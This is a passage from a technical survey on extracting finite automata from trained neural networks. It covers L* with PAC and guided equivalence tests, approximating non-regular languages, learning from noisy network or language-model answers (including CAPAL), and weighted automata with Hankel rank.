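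The search through hidden states can also stop too early. At the start of a run, both automata reflect only very short strings, so they may agree and both be wrong. Weiss and colleagues guard against this by making the first split of the vector space along up to ten dimensions at once, and by also testing each hypothesis on 100 random strings of up to ten symbols before accepting it.

They measured the effect of these safeguards on LSTMs with layers of 500 units, trained on random ten-state DFAs. With them, the extracted automata had ten states and agreed with the networks on every sampled string. Without the safeguards, the automata had 1.7 states on average and agreed on only about 55% of strings. Some of the method's success may therefore be due to random testing. On three of the Tomita grammars, the first counterexample came from the random strings.

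*Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, by Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, divides the space with flat boundaries, which take less computation than the curved ones of Weiss and colleagues. Its equivalence test covers only strings no longer than the longest training string. If a network learned the even-a's language from strings of up to 20 symbols and failed on everything longer, the test could not reveal this.

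### Using the hypothesis to choose the tests

A learner without access to hidden vectors can still use the structure of H. *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues, 2022) does this with a randomised version of the W-method. Each test starts with a prefix that leads to a chosen state of H, continues with random symbols, and ends with a suffix that helps to distinguish states. Many tests can therefore pass through a state that ordinary random strings almost never reach.

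They compared these guided tests with the search through hidden states and with PAC sampling, using L* as the learner each time. The networks had two layers of 50 units and classified all training and validation strings correctly. Each extraction had at most 500 seconds. Muškardin reports the number of states in the resulting automata, shown here next to the size of the minimal DFA for the intended language:

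| language | intended DFA | hidden states | PAC sampling | guided tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 1 | 2 | 2 | 25 | 46 |
| Tomita 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 44 |
| Tomita 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3,945 |
| Tomita 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Tomita 5 | 4 | 5 | 32 | 4,953 |
| Tomita 6 | 3 | 11,975 | 318 | 15,084 |
| Tomita 7 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 33 |

Each number is a proven lower bound on how many states an automaton needs to recognize the network's language. Tomita 1 contains the strings made up only of 1s, which a two-state automaton can recognize, but the language of the network trained on it needs at least 46 states. Guided tests found errors in every network except the one for Tomita 4.

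The numbers don't measure how often each automaton agrees with the network. A five-state DFA might agree with the Tomita 3 network on nearly all strings, and a much larger one might differ from it only on rare exceptions. Each result also comes from a single run, which Muškardin chose as typical of several.

A more detailed run on Tomita 3 shows why guided tests found so many more states. Both PAC sampling and guided tests soon reached the intended five-state DFA. These are the numbers of strings each then needed to refute successive hypotheses:

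| hypothesis refuted | PAC sampling | guided tests |
|---|---|---|
| intended DFA (5 states) | 33,929 | 1,428 |
| next | 20,143 | 11 |
| next | 30,111 | 124 |

The first error was the hardest to find for both methods. Once L* had added states to account for it, guided tests could start from those states, and they quickly found more errors nearby. PAC sampling kept drawing from the same distribution, so it gained nothing from what L* had learned.

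With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, Angluin's formula gives 6,685 strings for the third test. In this run, a sampler with those settings would have accepted the five-state DFA. The guarantee would still have held, because an error that turns up once in about 34,000 strings is far rarer than the one in 1,000 that ε allows.

Muškardin did use these settings on a network trained on balanced brackets, with random strings of 4 to 20 symbols. PAC sampling found two counterexamples and then accepted a hypothesis. Guided testing found a counterexample to that hypothesis after 15 strings, and over six rounds it averaged 166 strings per counterexample. A variant that favours symbols that change the state of H needed about seven. It suits this language because brackets change the state and letters don't. Muškardin warns that a PAC guarantee can give a false sense of security when D differs from the way people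 use the network.

The search through hidden states also stopped after two counterexamples on balanced brackets, and guided tests then refuted its result within five seconds. In the experiments of Weiss and colleagues, the same search had reached depth 8. The two groups trained their networks differently, and Muškardin took the training strings from DFAs that allow only a limited depth, such as five. Neither experiment therefore reliably shows how the search performs on other networks.

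Guided tests alone have no PAC guarantee, because the distribution of the test strings changes with every hypothesis. But a learner can run guided tests until they find no more counterexamples, and then apply Angluin's random test to the resulting hypothesis. If the random test finds a counterexample, the learner returns to guided tests. The final automaton then has the full PAC guarantee for D, and it has also passed guided tests on strings that are rare under D.

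A more thorough search helps describe N but can make it harder to recover the intended language T. On Tomita 3, the two searches that missed the network's errors returned the five-state DFA for T, while guided tests led L* to build those errors into an automaton with 3,945 states. But a weak search can also miss distinctions that T requires. On Tomita 7, the search through hidden states stopped at two states, although T needs five.

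## When the network's language is not regular

Random tests compare a hypothesis with the network one string at a time, so they work whether or not the network's language N is regular. Angluin's theorem about L* requires N to be regular, because it bounds the number of rounds by n, the number of states in the minimal DFA for N, and a non-regular language has no DFA. A network with fixed precision always has a finite n, but n may be so large that the bound is useless.

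### Every language is close to a regular one

For any language L, any distribution D over strings and any ε > 0, some finite language disagrees with L on a string drawn from D with probability at most ε. This truncation lemma holds because the probabilities of all string lengths add up to 1, so there is a length m such that D produces a longer string with probability at most ε. Let F contain the strings of L with at most m symbols. F is finite, and therefore regular, and it can differ from L only on strings longer than m.

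The lemma holds even for undecidable languages. An extracted DFA's agreement with a network on 99% of sampled strings is therefore no evidence that the network's language N is regular, since some DFA would agree that closely with any N. Mayr (2019), in *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks*, warns that there may be no DFA that meets the PAC condition when N is not regular. By the lemma, one always exists, but it may be too large to find or use.

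Marzouk proves a version of the lemma that counts queries. The learner labels the most probable strings until they cover all but a fraction ε of D, and any DFA that fits these labels has an error of at most ε. Suppose ε is 1% and D builds each string by adding random bits, stopping with probability 0.4 before each one. The learner must then label all 1,023 strings of up to nine bits. If D stops with probability 0.1 instead, the learner must label all strings of up to 43 bits, about 17.6 trillion.

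The lemma depends on fixing D first. Sin'ya (2020), in *Asymptotic Approximation by Regular Languages*, instead measures the share of wrongly classified strings as the length grows, so a finite language is no better than the empty one. Sin'ya cites a result by Eisman and Ravikumar about the language of strings with more a's than b's. If one regular language is contained in this language and another contains it, then for any threshold below 100%, there are arbitrarily long lengths at which the strings in the second but not the first make up a larger share of all strings of that length.

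For balanced brackets, by contrast, a DFA that rejects every string looks nearly perfect under this measure, because only 1.6% of strings of 20 brackets are balanced, and the share tends to zero as the strings get longer. An error rate therefore means little unless we also know how many of the tested strings N accepts.

### How many states a close approximation needs

For aⁿbⁿ, a DFA that is correct up to n = k needs only 2k + 2 states, which is how we got 22 states for k = 10. Suppose half of the test strings lie outside the language and the other half have the form aⁿbⁿ, where n starts at 0 and at each step grows by one with probability 0.9 and otherwise stops. The DFA is wrong only on strings aⁿbⁿ with n greater than k, so its error rate is ½ × 0.9ᵏ⁺¹. Reducing the error to 1% takes 76 states, and each further halving takes about 13 more.

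Other languages need far larger approximations. In the inner product modulo 2, a string of 2n bits consists of two halves x and y. The language contains the string if the number of positions where both halves have a 1 is odd. For n = 2, the table of first halves against second halves is:

| x | y = 00 | y = 01 | y = 10 | y = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
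| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For every n, any two rows agree in exactly half of the columns. If x and x′ differ in some position, flipping that bit of y changes the label in one row but not in the other. Flipping that bit therefore pairs up the columns, and the two rows agree in exactly one column of each pair.

A DFA's run on xy can be split between two people, one holding x and the other holding y. The first runs the DFA on x and sends only the resulting state to the second, who finishes the run on y. *Weighted automata are compact and actively learnable* (2020) takes this view of automata from Hromkovič and Schnitger and uses it to prove lower bounds for nondeterministic automata.

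If m first halves lead to the same state, the DFA must give all of them the same row of answers. The best it can do is take the majority label in each column. Because any two of the m rows agree only half the time, the majority is right on at most a fraction ½ + 1/(2√m) of the entries. This is the same margin that one would expect, roughly, from m coin flips. With s states in total, the average over all strings is greatest when every state receives equally many first halves, which gives

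accuracy ≤ ½ + ½√(s/2ⁿ).

For strings of 80 bits (n = 40), a DFA needs about 440 million states to reach 51% accuracy and 275 billion to reach 75%. A small circuit with 40 "and" gates and a parity gate computes the language exactly.

A DFA that makes a fixed number of passes over the string still needs exponentially many states, because the two people must exchange a number of bits proportional to n even if they can talk back and forth and use random bits. Lecture notes from MIT prove this communication bound using discrepancy, which Bun (2019), in *Lecture Notes 5*, presents as a central technique for such lower bounds.

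This is close to the worst possible case. *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (2019) points out that a network can be in at most |Σ|ⁿ configurations after n symbols, because there are only that many inputs. No theorem establishes whether a given trained network is more like aⁿbⁿ or more like the inner product. One could extract DFAs at several values of ε and measure how fast their size grows, although a learner may return a larger DFA than necessary.

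### What remains of L*

If L* with random tests stops, its PAC guarantee holds for any N, because the bound on each test's probability of accepting a hypothesis that disagrees with the network too often doesn't rely on a DFA for N. Each round also ends. A given set of suffixes allows only finitely many different rows, and L* adds a suffix only to separate strings in S that share a row. Closing the table never adds a string whose row is already in S, so L* eventually has none left to separate.

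L* is no longer guaranteed to finish within n rounds or return a minimal DFA for N when N's language is not regular. Because it might run forever, Khmelnitsky and colleagues set a maximum number of rounds.

If L* runs forever, however, the error of its hypotheses tends to zero with probability 1. In Angluin's version, every counterexample stays in the table, so no string can be a counterexample twice. For any ε > 0, the truncation lemma gives a finite set of strings with total probability greater than 1 − ε under D. Whenever a hypothesis has error at least ε, a random counterexample has at least some fixed positive probability of coming from this set. Since each string in the set can be a counterexample only once, the error is at least ε for only finitely many hypotheses, with probability 1.

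The run may still continue because Angluin's tests keep getting longer, and longer tests catch smaller errors. A slower schedule solves this by letting the i-th test accept a bad hypothesis with probability at most δ/(i(i + 1)) instead of Angluin's δ/2ⁱ. These probabilities also add up to δ, but the length of the tests grows only with the logarithm of i. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the hundredth test needs 1,222 strings instead of 7,232.

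Once the error has fallen below ε/4, the probability of passing the i-th test shrinks no faster than i^(−2/3). The sum of these probabilities is infinite, so L* stops with probability 1, whatever N is, but there is no useful limit on how long this takes. On the inner product, L* would first have to build an enormous table.

### Stopping at a limit

Mayr and Yovine's bounded L* avoids non-termination by limiting the number of states and the length of membership queries. It stops when a hypothesis passes its random test or when it exceeds either limit, and returns the last hypothesis.

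A hypothesis that passed its test has the usual PAC guarantee. One that L* returned because of a limit has failed its last test, but the number of failures still says something about its error. Mayr shows that if k of r random strings reveal a disagreement, one can claim with confidence 1 − δ that the error is at most

ε* = (ln C(r, k) + ln(1/δ)) / (r − k),

where C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k strings out of r. With ε = δ = 0.05, the tenth test uses 199 strings. If three of them reveal a disagreement, ε* is 8.7%, although the observed rate is only 1.5%.

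A fresh sample drawn after the run gives a simpler certificate and avoids any doubt about whether the last test influenced the decision to stop. By a formula that Khmelnitsky and colleagues use, 18,445 random strings are enough to estimate any automaton's error to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however the learner found the automaton.

In Mayr's experiments, repeated runs of bounded L* on the same network produced different DFAs. One LSTM had learned its intended language poorly, misclassifying 43% of test strings. With a limit of ten states, all 20 runs reached the limit and produced six different DFAs with 11 to 13 states. None had passed its test, yet their measured errors relative to the network were below the 5% target. A second LSTM, trained on other data from the same language, misclassified 33%. With a limit of 12 symbols per query, 20 runs produced 11 different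 DFAs with 4 to 27 states, all with errors above 5%.

A regular language has only one minimal DFA, so two exact extractions must give the same machine. Two runs of bounded L* can give different machines, and a feature that appears in only one run may be an accident of sampling.

An imperfect automaton can still be informative. Mayr trained a network on valid sequences of actions in an online shop, and it misclassified only one of about 16,000 test strings. But the network accepted a sequence in which a customer adds a product to the cart, empties the cart and then buys. Most of the extracted automata rejected this sequence, so comparing them with the network exposed the error.

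### Looking for the best automaton of a given size

If no small DFA describes N exactly, we can look for the small DFA that comes closest. Agnostic learning makes no assumption about the target. The learner succeeds if its hypothesis's error is at most ε above the lowest error of any member of a chosen class.

If the class contains all DFAs, the truncation lemma makes this standard trivial, because some DFA has an error as close to zero as we like. The problem becomes meaningful only if size matters. Marzouk compares the learner with all DFAs but assumes that the number of states needed to come within ε of the best possible error grows no faster than 1/ε. The strings come from a reference language model, so that the error reflects the inputs that matter in practice. The learner draws random strings, labels them with the network, and chooses the DFA with the lowest sum of its error on the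 sample and a penalty for its size. The number of strings it needs is of the order of

(|Σ| log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε³.

The aⁿbⁿ example easily meets Marzouk's assumption, since its DFAs grow only with log(1/ε). Marzouk notes that growth polynomial in 1/ε would also suffice, though it would require more samples. If long strings are exponentially rare, truncation always gives DFAs of polynomial size, but the polynomial's degree can be very high. For random strings that stop with probability 0.1 before each symbol, the degree is about 6.6 with two symbols and 35 with the email network's 38 symbols.

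This bound is on the number of strings, not on computing time. Choosing the best DFA for a sample includes the NP-hard problem of finding a small DFA that fits the sample. Membership queries let the learner avoid that problem when N had a small DFA, but Feldman (2009) proves in *On The Power of Membership Queries in Agnostic Learning* that they do not help an agnostic learner that must work for every distribution.

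The proof turns any agnostic learner that uses queries into one that does not. The new learner draws a large random sample with labels and runs the original learner on that sample alone. It answers each query with the recorded label if the string is in the sample, and with a made-up label, such as "reject", otherwise. These answers describe a legitimate target, because an agnostic learner must handle any target. The original learner therefore finds a hypothesis that is nearly the best for the sample, and if the sample is large enough, that hypothesis is also nearly the best for the real distribution.

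Agnostic learning of DFAs includes the case in which a small DFA fits exactly, so under Kearns and Valiant's assumptions it is intractable even with queries, whatever form the hypothesis takes. L* is exempt from this result only because a small DFA for N constrains how the answers on different strings relate to one another.

Feldman's argument needs a learner that works for every distribution, because it replaces the real distribution with the sample. For a fixed distribution, queries can help. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) mentions that with queries and uniformly random inputs, a learner can efficiently learn functions that depend on only a few of the input bits. The theorem also allows arbitrary targets, and trained networks may be much more orderly.

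### Learning a grammar with a stack

For a language with nested brackets, a richer class of models can work better than an ever larger DFA. Da Silva and Yovine extract visibly pushdown grammars, which describe languages that a machine with a stack can recognize. Each symbol has a fixed effect on the stack, either adding an item, removing one, or leaving the stack unchanged. A two-rule grammar describes balanced brackets of every depth, while a DFA needs more states for each extra level.

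Every well-matched string corresponds to a tree that records which brackets match. A version of L* for trees can therefore learn the grammar, using random trees instead of random strings in each test. The PAC guarantee then applies to the distribution over trees.

The original algorithm assumes, without checking, that the network rejects every string whose brackets do not match. Da Silva and Yovine add a check for this. If the network accepts even one such string, N lies outside the class as they define it. They ran this check 24,228 times across 15 languages inside the class and found no violations.

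A transformer trained on balanced brackets did much worse. It accepted 33 of the 78 mismatched strings that came up during a run of the original algorithm. That run still extracted exactly the two-rule grammar for balanced brackets, so the grammar alone would suggest that the network had learned its task. A second version of the learner uses the network's answers on mismatched strings to build its automaton, so it explores more of them. The network accepted 9,535 of 12,001, some with too many opening brackets and some with too many closing ones. The resulting tree automaton had 53 states instead of two.

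The grammar therefore describes the intended language T well but N poorly. The share of accepted strings, 79%, does not estimate how far N departs from the class, because the learner's run determined which strings came up. Da Silva and Yovine say an estimate would require separate random samples from a fixed distribution.

N can also fall outside this class without being complicated. One of their artificial targets accepts every string, so it violates the rule on mismatched brackets wherever it applies, but a DFA with one state recognizes it.

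## Learning when the teacher's answers are sometimes wrong

If the aim is to recover the intended language T, the network's answers are only evidence about T, and some of them are wrong. In Gold's model, even one wrong label in an unknown place makes T unidentifiable, however much data the learner has. Positive results therefore need a further assumption, such as random errors or a second source of information that makes no errors.

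### Errors that repetition cannot remove

Errors are easiest to correct in a model that Yasubumi Sakakibara proposed in 1991, in which each answer is wrong with some probability, independently of all earlier answers, including those to the same question. His remedy, as Angluin and Slonim describe it in *Randomly Fallible Teachers*, is to repeat each query until the majority answer is almost certainly right. If each answer is wrong 10% of the time, the majority of nine answers is wrong only about 0.09% of the time. L* can then run unchanged, with each query asked nine times.

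Repeating a question can't correct persistent errors, such as the email network's acceptance of 25.net. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, note that such errors are generally harder to handle. A learner can make any errors persistent by storing and reusing the first answer to each question, but it can't do the reverse.

A language model that samples its answers may not fit Sakakibara's model, even though it can answer the same question differently each time, as Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2026) explain in *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*. They call an error persistent if the model gives the right answer less than half the time, in which case a majority vote converges on the wrong answer. If the model is right 40% of the time, the majority of nine answers is right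 27% of the time, and the majority of 101 answers only about 2% of the time.

They found such errors in GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They asked it whether binary strings represent multiples of three, with 30 samples per string. On several strings, the model gave the right answer less than half the time. Current models are much stronger and would probably make fewer errors on this task. But for any model, taking more samples can't correct the answer to a question it usually gets wrong.

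### Letting many suffixes vote

Ron and Rubinfeld (1995), in *Learning Fallible Deterministic Finite Automata*, proved that DFAs can be learned despite persistent errors if the errors are random. In their model, each string's label is wrong with a fixed probability η below ½, independently of the other labels, and repeating a query returns the same label. Their algorithm uses membership queries to learn the DFA in polynomial time, to any desired accuracy under the uniform distribution.

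Such a result is possible because a learner can ask about many different strings whose correct labels are related. If two prefixes x and y lead to the same state of T, then xz and yz have the same correct label for any suffix z. The teacher's answers for xz and yz therefore differ only if exactly one is wrong, which happens with probability 2η(1 − η), or 18% for η = 0.1.

If x and y lead to different states and z distinguishes them, the answers differ when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 1 − 2η(1 − η), or 82%. Let d be the share of suffixes that distinguish x from y. The expected rate of disagreement is then

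(1 − d) · 2η(1 − η) + d · (1 − 2η(1 − η)) = 2η(1 − η) + d(1 − 2η)².

Each suffix thus gives one vote on whether x and y share a state. No single vote is reliable, but prefixes with different states produce more disagreements on average, by a margin of d(1 − 2η)². The learner tries m random suffixes and puts its threshold in the middle of this margin. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent trials, says that the observed rate is within √(ln(2/α)/2m) of the expected rate with probability at least 1 − α. Setting this distance equal to half the margin gives

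m = 2 ln(2/α) / (d²(1 − 2η)⁴).

With η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the numbers are:

| share d of suffixes that distinguish | disagreement, same state | disagreement, different states | suffixes needed (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 82% | 18 |
| 0.5 | 18% | 50% | 72 |
| 0.01 | 18% | 18.64% | 180,000 |

The even-a's language is the easiest case, because every suffix distinguishes Even from Odd. Combination locks are the hardest, since only one suffix in 2^ℓ may distinguish two states. The number of suffixes needed also rises steeply with noise. For d = 0.5, an error rate of 40% requires about 18,400 suffixes instead of 72, and at 50% the answers contain no information.

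A learner has to compare many pairs of prefixes, so a 5% risk of error per comparison is too high. Reducing that risk takes relatively few extra suffixes, because m grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Keeping the total risk at 5% over 10,000 comparisons raises the number of suffixes per comparison from 72 to about 252.

The learner must also decide whether each state accepts, but the label of any one prefix may be wrong. After grouping the prefixes that lead to the same state, it can take the majority of their labels. The labels of nine different prefixes are then as useful as nine independent answers to the same question in Sakakibara's model.

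This calculation requires the errors on all 2m strings to be independent, so the strings must at least be different. Two of them can be the same if the suffixes vary in length. For example, if x is ε and y is b, adding the suffix ba to x gives the same string as adding a to y. Using different suffixes of a single length avoids this. To have 180,000 of them over two letters, the learner needs suffixes of at least 18 symbols.

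Ron and Rubinfeld's theorem also depends on the uniform distribution. If very few suffixes distinguish two states, the learner can't feasibly separate them. Merging them often adds little error under the uniform distribution, because random strings seldom contain those suffixes. But if the strings that matter in practice often contain them, the merged automaton may be useless.

### A finite number of errors and a perfect equivalence oracle

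Angluin and colleagues do not assume that errors are random. In their model, an adversary chooses a finite set of strings, and the teacher answers every membership query about them wrongly. Equivalence queries still receive correct answers about T. They show that DFAs remain learnable in polynomial time, with an algorithm called LearnAnyway:

1. It runs an ordinary learner such as L* and stores every counterexample with its correct label.
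2. Before each membership query, it checks whether the string is already among the stored counterexamples. If so, it uses the stored label.
3. If a new counterexample contradicts an earlier membership answer, it discards everything except the counterexamples and starts the learner again.

Suppose T is the language of strings with an even number of a's, and the teacher wrongly rejects aa. Until the learner discovers the error, all the answers it receives are consistent with T minus the string aa, which has a five-state DFA. If L* proposes that DFA, the only possible counterexample is aa. LearnAnyway then restarts with the correct label for aa and finds the two-state DFA for T.

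The general proof is similar. Changing the labels of finitely many strings leaves a regular language regular, and the number of states grows only polynomially with the number and length of those strings. Each run therefore ends in polynomial time, either with T or with the discovery of a new error. The learner never gets a wrong answer for a corrected string again, so it restarts at most once per error.

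A network that fails on half of all long strings makes infinitely many errors, so this theorem gives no time bound for it. The equivalence oracle is a bigger problem. It must check H against T, but comparing H with the network only checks it against the network's language N, and an exact comparison is usually infeasible anyway. If the network's only error is to reject aa, such a comparison would wrongly accept the five-state machine. The oracle therefore needs another source of information about T.

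Angluin and Slonim also combine faulty membership answers with perfect equivalence answers, and they describe a situation in which this makes sense. A learner predicts the labels of a sequence of examples and sees each correct label afterwards. Between examples, a teacher who knows only some of the answers helps the learner. In extraction, strings with trusted labels could play a similar role to the labels revealed after each prediction. If H passes Angluin's random test on fresh strings of this kind, the PAC guarantee applies to T itself. Because the network is then used only to construct H, its errors can slow the construction without invalidating the guarantee.

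### CAPAL

Chen and colleagues' algorithm, CAPAL, combines voting with a perfect equivalence oracle. It is meant for settings where a language model answers membership queries about a rule written in English. In one example, a designer describes how cars should drive in a city, the model judges sample trajectories, and a driving simulator searches for counterexamples.

CAPAL follows L* but allows some disagreement between matching rows of the table. It first estimates the error rate η from a small number of queries. It then treats two prefixes as the same state if their disagreement rate is at most 2η(1 − η) plus a tolerance based on Hoeffding's inequality. A tree of distinguishing suffixes keeps the number of new queries low. When the oracle returns a counterexample, CAPAL uses Rivest and Schapire's method to look for a wrong transition and adds a suffix to expose it. If there is no wrong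 transition, it treats the final state's accept-or-reject label as wrong and flips it.

In a run on the even-`a`'s language with 10% noise, the teacher wrongly accepted the string `a`. The first hypothesis had the right two states and transitions, but both states were accepting. The oracle returned `a` as a counterexample, CAPAL corrected the label, and the second hypothesis was right.

The run's first-round disagreement rates are multiples of one eighth, so it apparently used only eight suffixes as votes, with a threshold of 0.3. With 10% noise, the disagreement rate between two prefixes that lead to the same state exceeds that threshold about 16% of the time. CAPAL caps its tolerance, and when the cap takes effect, Hoeffding's inequality no longer guarantees the chosen confidence.

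Chen and colleagues prove that CAPAL finds the exact DFA with high probability, using about as many queries as L* if the number of votes per comparison is constant. They treat this number as constant for a fixed error rate and confidence level, but it also depends on d, the share of suffixes that distinguish the two states being compared. Their termination proof has a related weakness because it counts two states as separated once CAPAL has added a suffix that distinguishes them. That suffix is only one of m in a vote, and on a combination lock the others can outvote it.

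For their experiments, Chen and colleagues gathered 200 DFAs with 2 to 50 states, each with a short description in English. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered the membership queries, and the equivalence oracle was perfect. The last three columns show how many of the DFAs each algorithm learned exactly:

| how GPT-4o answered | wrong answers | L* | LearnAnyway | CAPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
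| directly | 15.6% | 7% | 11% | 25% |
| after step-by-step reasoning | 6.8% | 39% | 50% | 57% |
| reasoning, then a check | 4.4% | 43% | 71% | 68% |
| reasoning, with contrasting examples | 4.7% | 54% | 71% | 82% |
| by writing a program once | 1.3% | 68% | 79% | 93% |

CAPAL did best in four of the five rows. The unrounded results are all multiples of 1/28, so they seem to come from 28 DFAs instead of 200. If so, LearnAnyway leads by one DFA in the third row, and CAPAL leads by two in the second. Better answers made more difference than a better learner, since plain L* with the program's answers learned more DFAs than CAPAL did with answers from step-by-step reasoning.

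Chen and colleagues also tested CAPAL with an equivalence oracle that fails to reject a wrong hypothesis with a probability of up to 10%. CAPAL's accuracy was typically 80% to 95%, but returned to nearly 100% when it queried the oracle up to four times before accepting a hypothesis. However, the simulated oracle failed independently each time, as in Sakakibara's model. A real search for counterexamples might miss the same rare strings on every attempt.

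### What L* does with noise

L* has no mechanism for handling wrong answers, but it might still remove some of them, because a DFA of limited size can't record every exception. To test this, Khmelnitsky and colleagues generated random DFAs with 20 to 60 states, added errors to each to make a noisy device, and ran Kearns and Vazirani's optimised version of L* on it. They replaced equivalence queries with random tests, using strings that averaged 99 symbols and ε = δ = 0.005. Each run had at most 250 rounds. They measured whether the extracted DFA was closer to the original DFA than the noisy device was.

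In one experiment with 50 DFAs, the device flipped each string's label with a small probability and kept that label for the rest of the run:

| labels flipped | strings on which the extracted DFA differs from the original |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% |
| 0.5% | 4.4% |
| 0.25% | 0.33% |
| 0.15% | 0.027% |
| 0.1% | 0.006% |

When the device flipped one label in 1,000, the DFA extracted by L* made about 94% fewer errors than the device. When the device flipped one in 100, the DFA made more than twelve times as many errors as the device. Their error rates were equal at a flip rate somewhere between 0.15% and 0.25%. The threshold was similar when the noise changed random symbols in the input before classification.

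A plausible reason for the sharp change is that L* may rely on a single wrong answer when deciding where a transition leads. A DFA with 40 states and 12 symbols has 480 transitions. If a run uses them all equally often, a string of 99 symbols passes through any given one with probability about 19%, so one misdirected transition can affect many strings. Ron and Rubinfeld's algorithm can handle random noise at any rate below 50%, so 1% is not hard in itself, but L*, unlike their algorithm, doesn't check its answers against one another.

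Khmelnitsky and colleagues also tested errors that follow a rule. They gave each symbol a whole number as its weight, and the device wrongly accepted any string whose weights, added to a starting value, came to zero or less. A DFA can't in general keep track of such a sum. Across about 160 DFAs, L* did not reduce these errors on average at any noise level. In the group with the least noise, the device differed from the original DFA on 0.025% of strings, and the extracted DFA differed from the original on 0.035%. The extracted DFA differed from the noisy device on only 0.021% of strings, so L* was partly learning the errors.

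A further experiment mixed the two kinds of noise by confining random errors to strings that begin with aaa. The original DFA rejected all of these strings, but the device accepted each with probability ½. In about 300 trials, the extracted DFA was closer on average to the original than to a version that accepts all strings beginning with aaa. The difference was modest, with a ratio between 1.2 and 1.3.

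Khmelnitsky and colleagues conclude that L* works better the less structure the errors have. They support this with a theorem that if every string's label is flipped independently with a fixed probability p between 0 and 1, the resulting language is almost surely not recursively enumerable, meaning that no computer program can list its strings.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues prove this in a few lines. For any fixed language L′, the probability that the noisy language agrees with L′ on the first n strings is at most max(p, 1 − p)ⁿ. This bound tends to zero as n grows, so the noisy language equals L′ with probability zero. There are only countably many programs, and hence only countably many recursively enumerable languages. A countable sum of zeros is zero, so the noisy language is recursively enumerable with probability zero.

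### Which kind of error a trained network makes

A network's errors are never random in the sense of this theorem. A network that runs on a computer is a program, so N is recursively enumerable, and the same program combined with a DFA for T can list every string on which the two differ. The random flips in the experiments presumably also came from a program, a pseudorandom number generator, but L* still removed most of them when they were rare enough. This kind of randomness therefore matters less to a learner than whether errors on different strings are related in a way that affects its queries.

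Several findings suggest that a model's errors are correlated across strings. Trained transformers are often accurate up to some string length and less accurate beyond it, so a model that errs on one long string is more likely to err on others. Da Silva and Yovine's transformer for balanced brackets accepted most of the mismatched strings that came up in one run, so it gave the same wrong answer to many strings with the same defect.

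Learners also tend to ask about strings that are unlike the training data. Angluin and colleagues mention a similar problem with human teachers, which arose when Lang and Baum tried to train a recogniser for handwritten digits by asking people about images their algorithm had generated. Many of the images looked like a blur between a 5 and a 7, and people's answers were very inconsistent. Angluin and Slonim suggest that a realistic teacher might be least reliable near the boundary of a concept. They add that such errors are harder to define and analyse than random ones, which may explain why most theorems are about random errors.

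Other networks make errors that seem to have no simple description. L* found no small automaton for the email network, and its automaton for Muškardin's Tomita 3 network kept growing as guided tests uncovered errors. Scattered, unrelated errors would produce such growth, as would errors that depend on a count, like those in the experiment with weighted symbols, so the growth shows only that no small DFA describes the errors.

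Overall, the evidence favors structured errors over independent ones, at least on strings that differ from the training data. There is little evidence either way for strings that resemble the training data, because well-trained networks make few errors on them. GPT-4o-mini's errors on multiples of three are persistent, but this doesn't show whether its errors on different strings are independent.

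Structured errors can make a vote fail. The network described earlier, which recognizes the even-a's language up to length 20 and rejects all longer strings, is an example. Suppose the learner uses suffixes of ten symbols to compare the prefixes ε and b¹⁵, which lead to the same state of T. Every answer after ε is right, but the strings that begin with b¹⁵ have 25 symbols, so the network rejects them all. The answers therefore differ on half of the suffixes. The overall error rate is 25%, and independent errors at that rate would give a disagreement rate of only 37.5%. The learner wrongly concludes that the two prefixes lead to different states, and testing more suffixes strengthens the apparent evidence for that conclusion.

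The learner can just as easily merge prefixes that it should keep separate. For example, b²⁰ and ab¹⁹ lead to different states of T, but the network rejects both when any non-empty suffix is added. Their disagreement rate is therefore zero, and the learner merges them.

Researchers could measure how far real networks depart from the random model by training them on languages with known DFAs. If errors are independent and occur at a rate of 10%, a network's answers for two prefixes that reach the same state should differ on about 180 of 1,000 suffixes, with a standard deviation of 12. A difference on 300 would be clear evidence that the errors are not independent. No one seems to have published this measurement for trained recurrent networks or transformers.

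Without it, a learner can query only strings of the lengths the network was trained on, so that length can't cause the errors, but this limits the number of votes. If strings may have at most 20 symbols over {a, b} and the prefixes have up to five, there are 32,768 suffixes of 15 symbols. With independent errors at a rate of 10%, these can separate two states only if at least about 2.3% of them distinguish the two.

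## What can be proved when the model also returns probabilities

A language model returns a probability for every possible next token, which gives a learner much more information than "accept" or "reject". DFAs remain hard to learn from random strings with next-symbol labels, which record only whether each token is permitted. Since 2024, researchers have proved stronger results for learners that choose their own prefixes and see the probabilities that follow, or at least samples from them. In these results, the rank of a matrix plays the role that the number of states plays for L*.

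### From distinct rows to rank

Let f(w) be the probability a model assigns to the string w. The Hankel matrix of f is the Myhill–Nerode table with probabilities in place of 0s and 1s, so the entry for prefix p and suffix s is f(ps). Its rank is the largest number of rows such that none is a weighted sum of the others.

The matching machine is a weighted automaton, which holds n numbers, one for each of its n states. Each symbol has a matrix that turns these numbers into n new ones, and a weighted sum of the final numbers gives the output. A DFA is the special case in which exactly one number is 1 at any time and the rest are 0. Carlyle and Paz (1971) and Fliess (1974) proved that a weighted automaton can compute f if and only if the Hankel matrix has finite rank, and that this rank is the number of states in the smallest such automaton. *Towards an AAK Theory Approach to Approximate Minimization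 in the Multi-Letter Case* (2022) builds on this theorem.

Rank can be far smaller than the number of distinct rows. Suppose a source produces strings of a's and has two modes. It picks one by a fair coin flip at the start and never changes it. Before each symbol, it stops with probability ½ in the long mode and ¾ in the short mode. The more a's have appeared, the more likely it is that the source is in the long mode. Dividing each row of the Hankel matrix by the probability of its prefix gives the chances of what comes next:

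| prefix | chance of long mode | no more a's | one more | two more |
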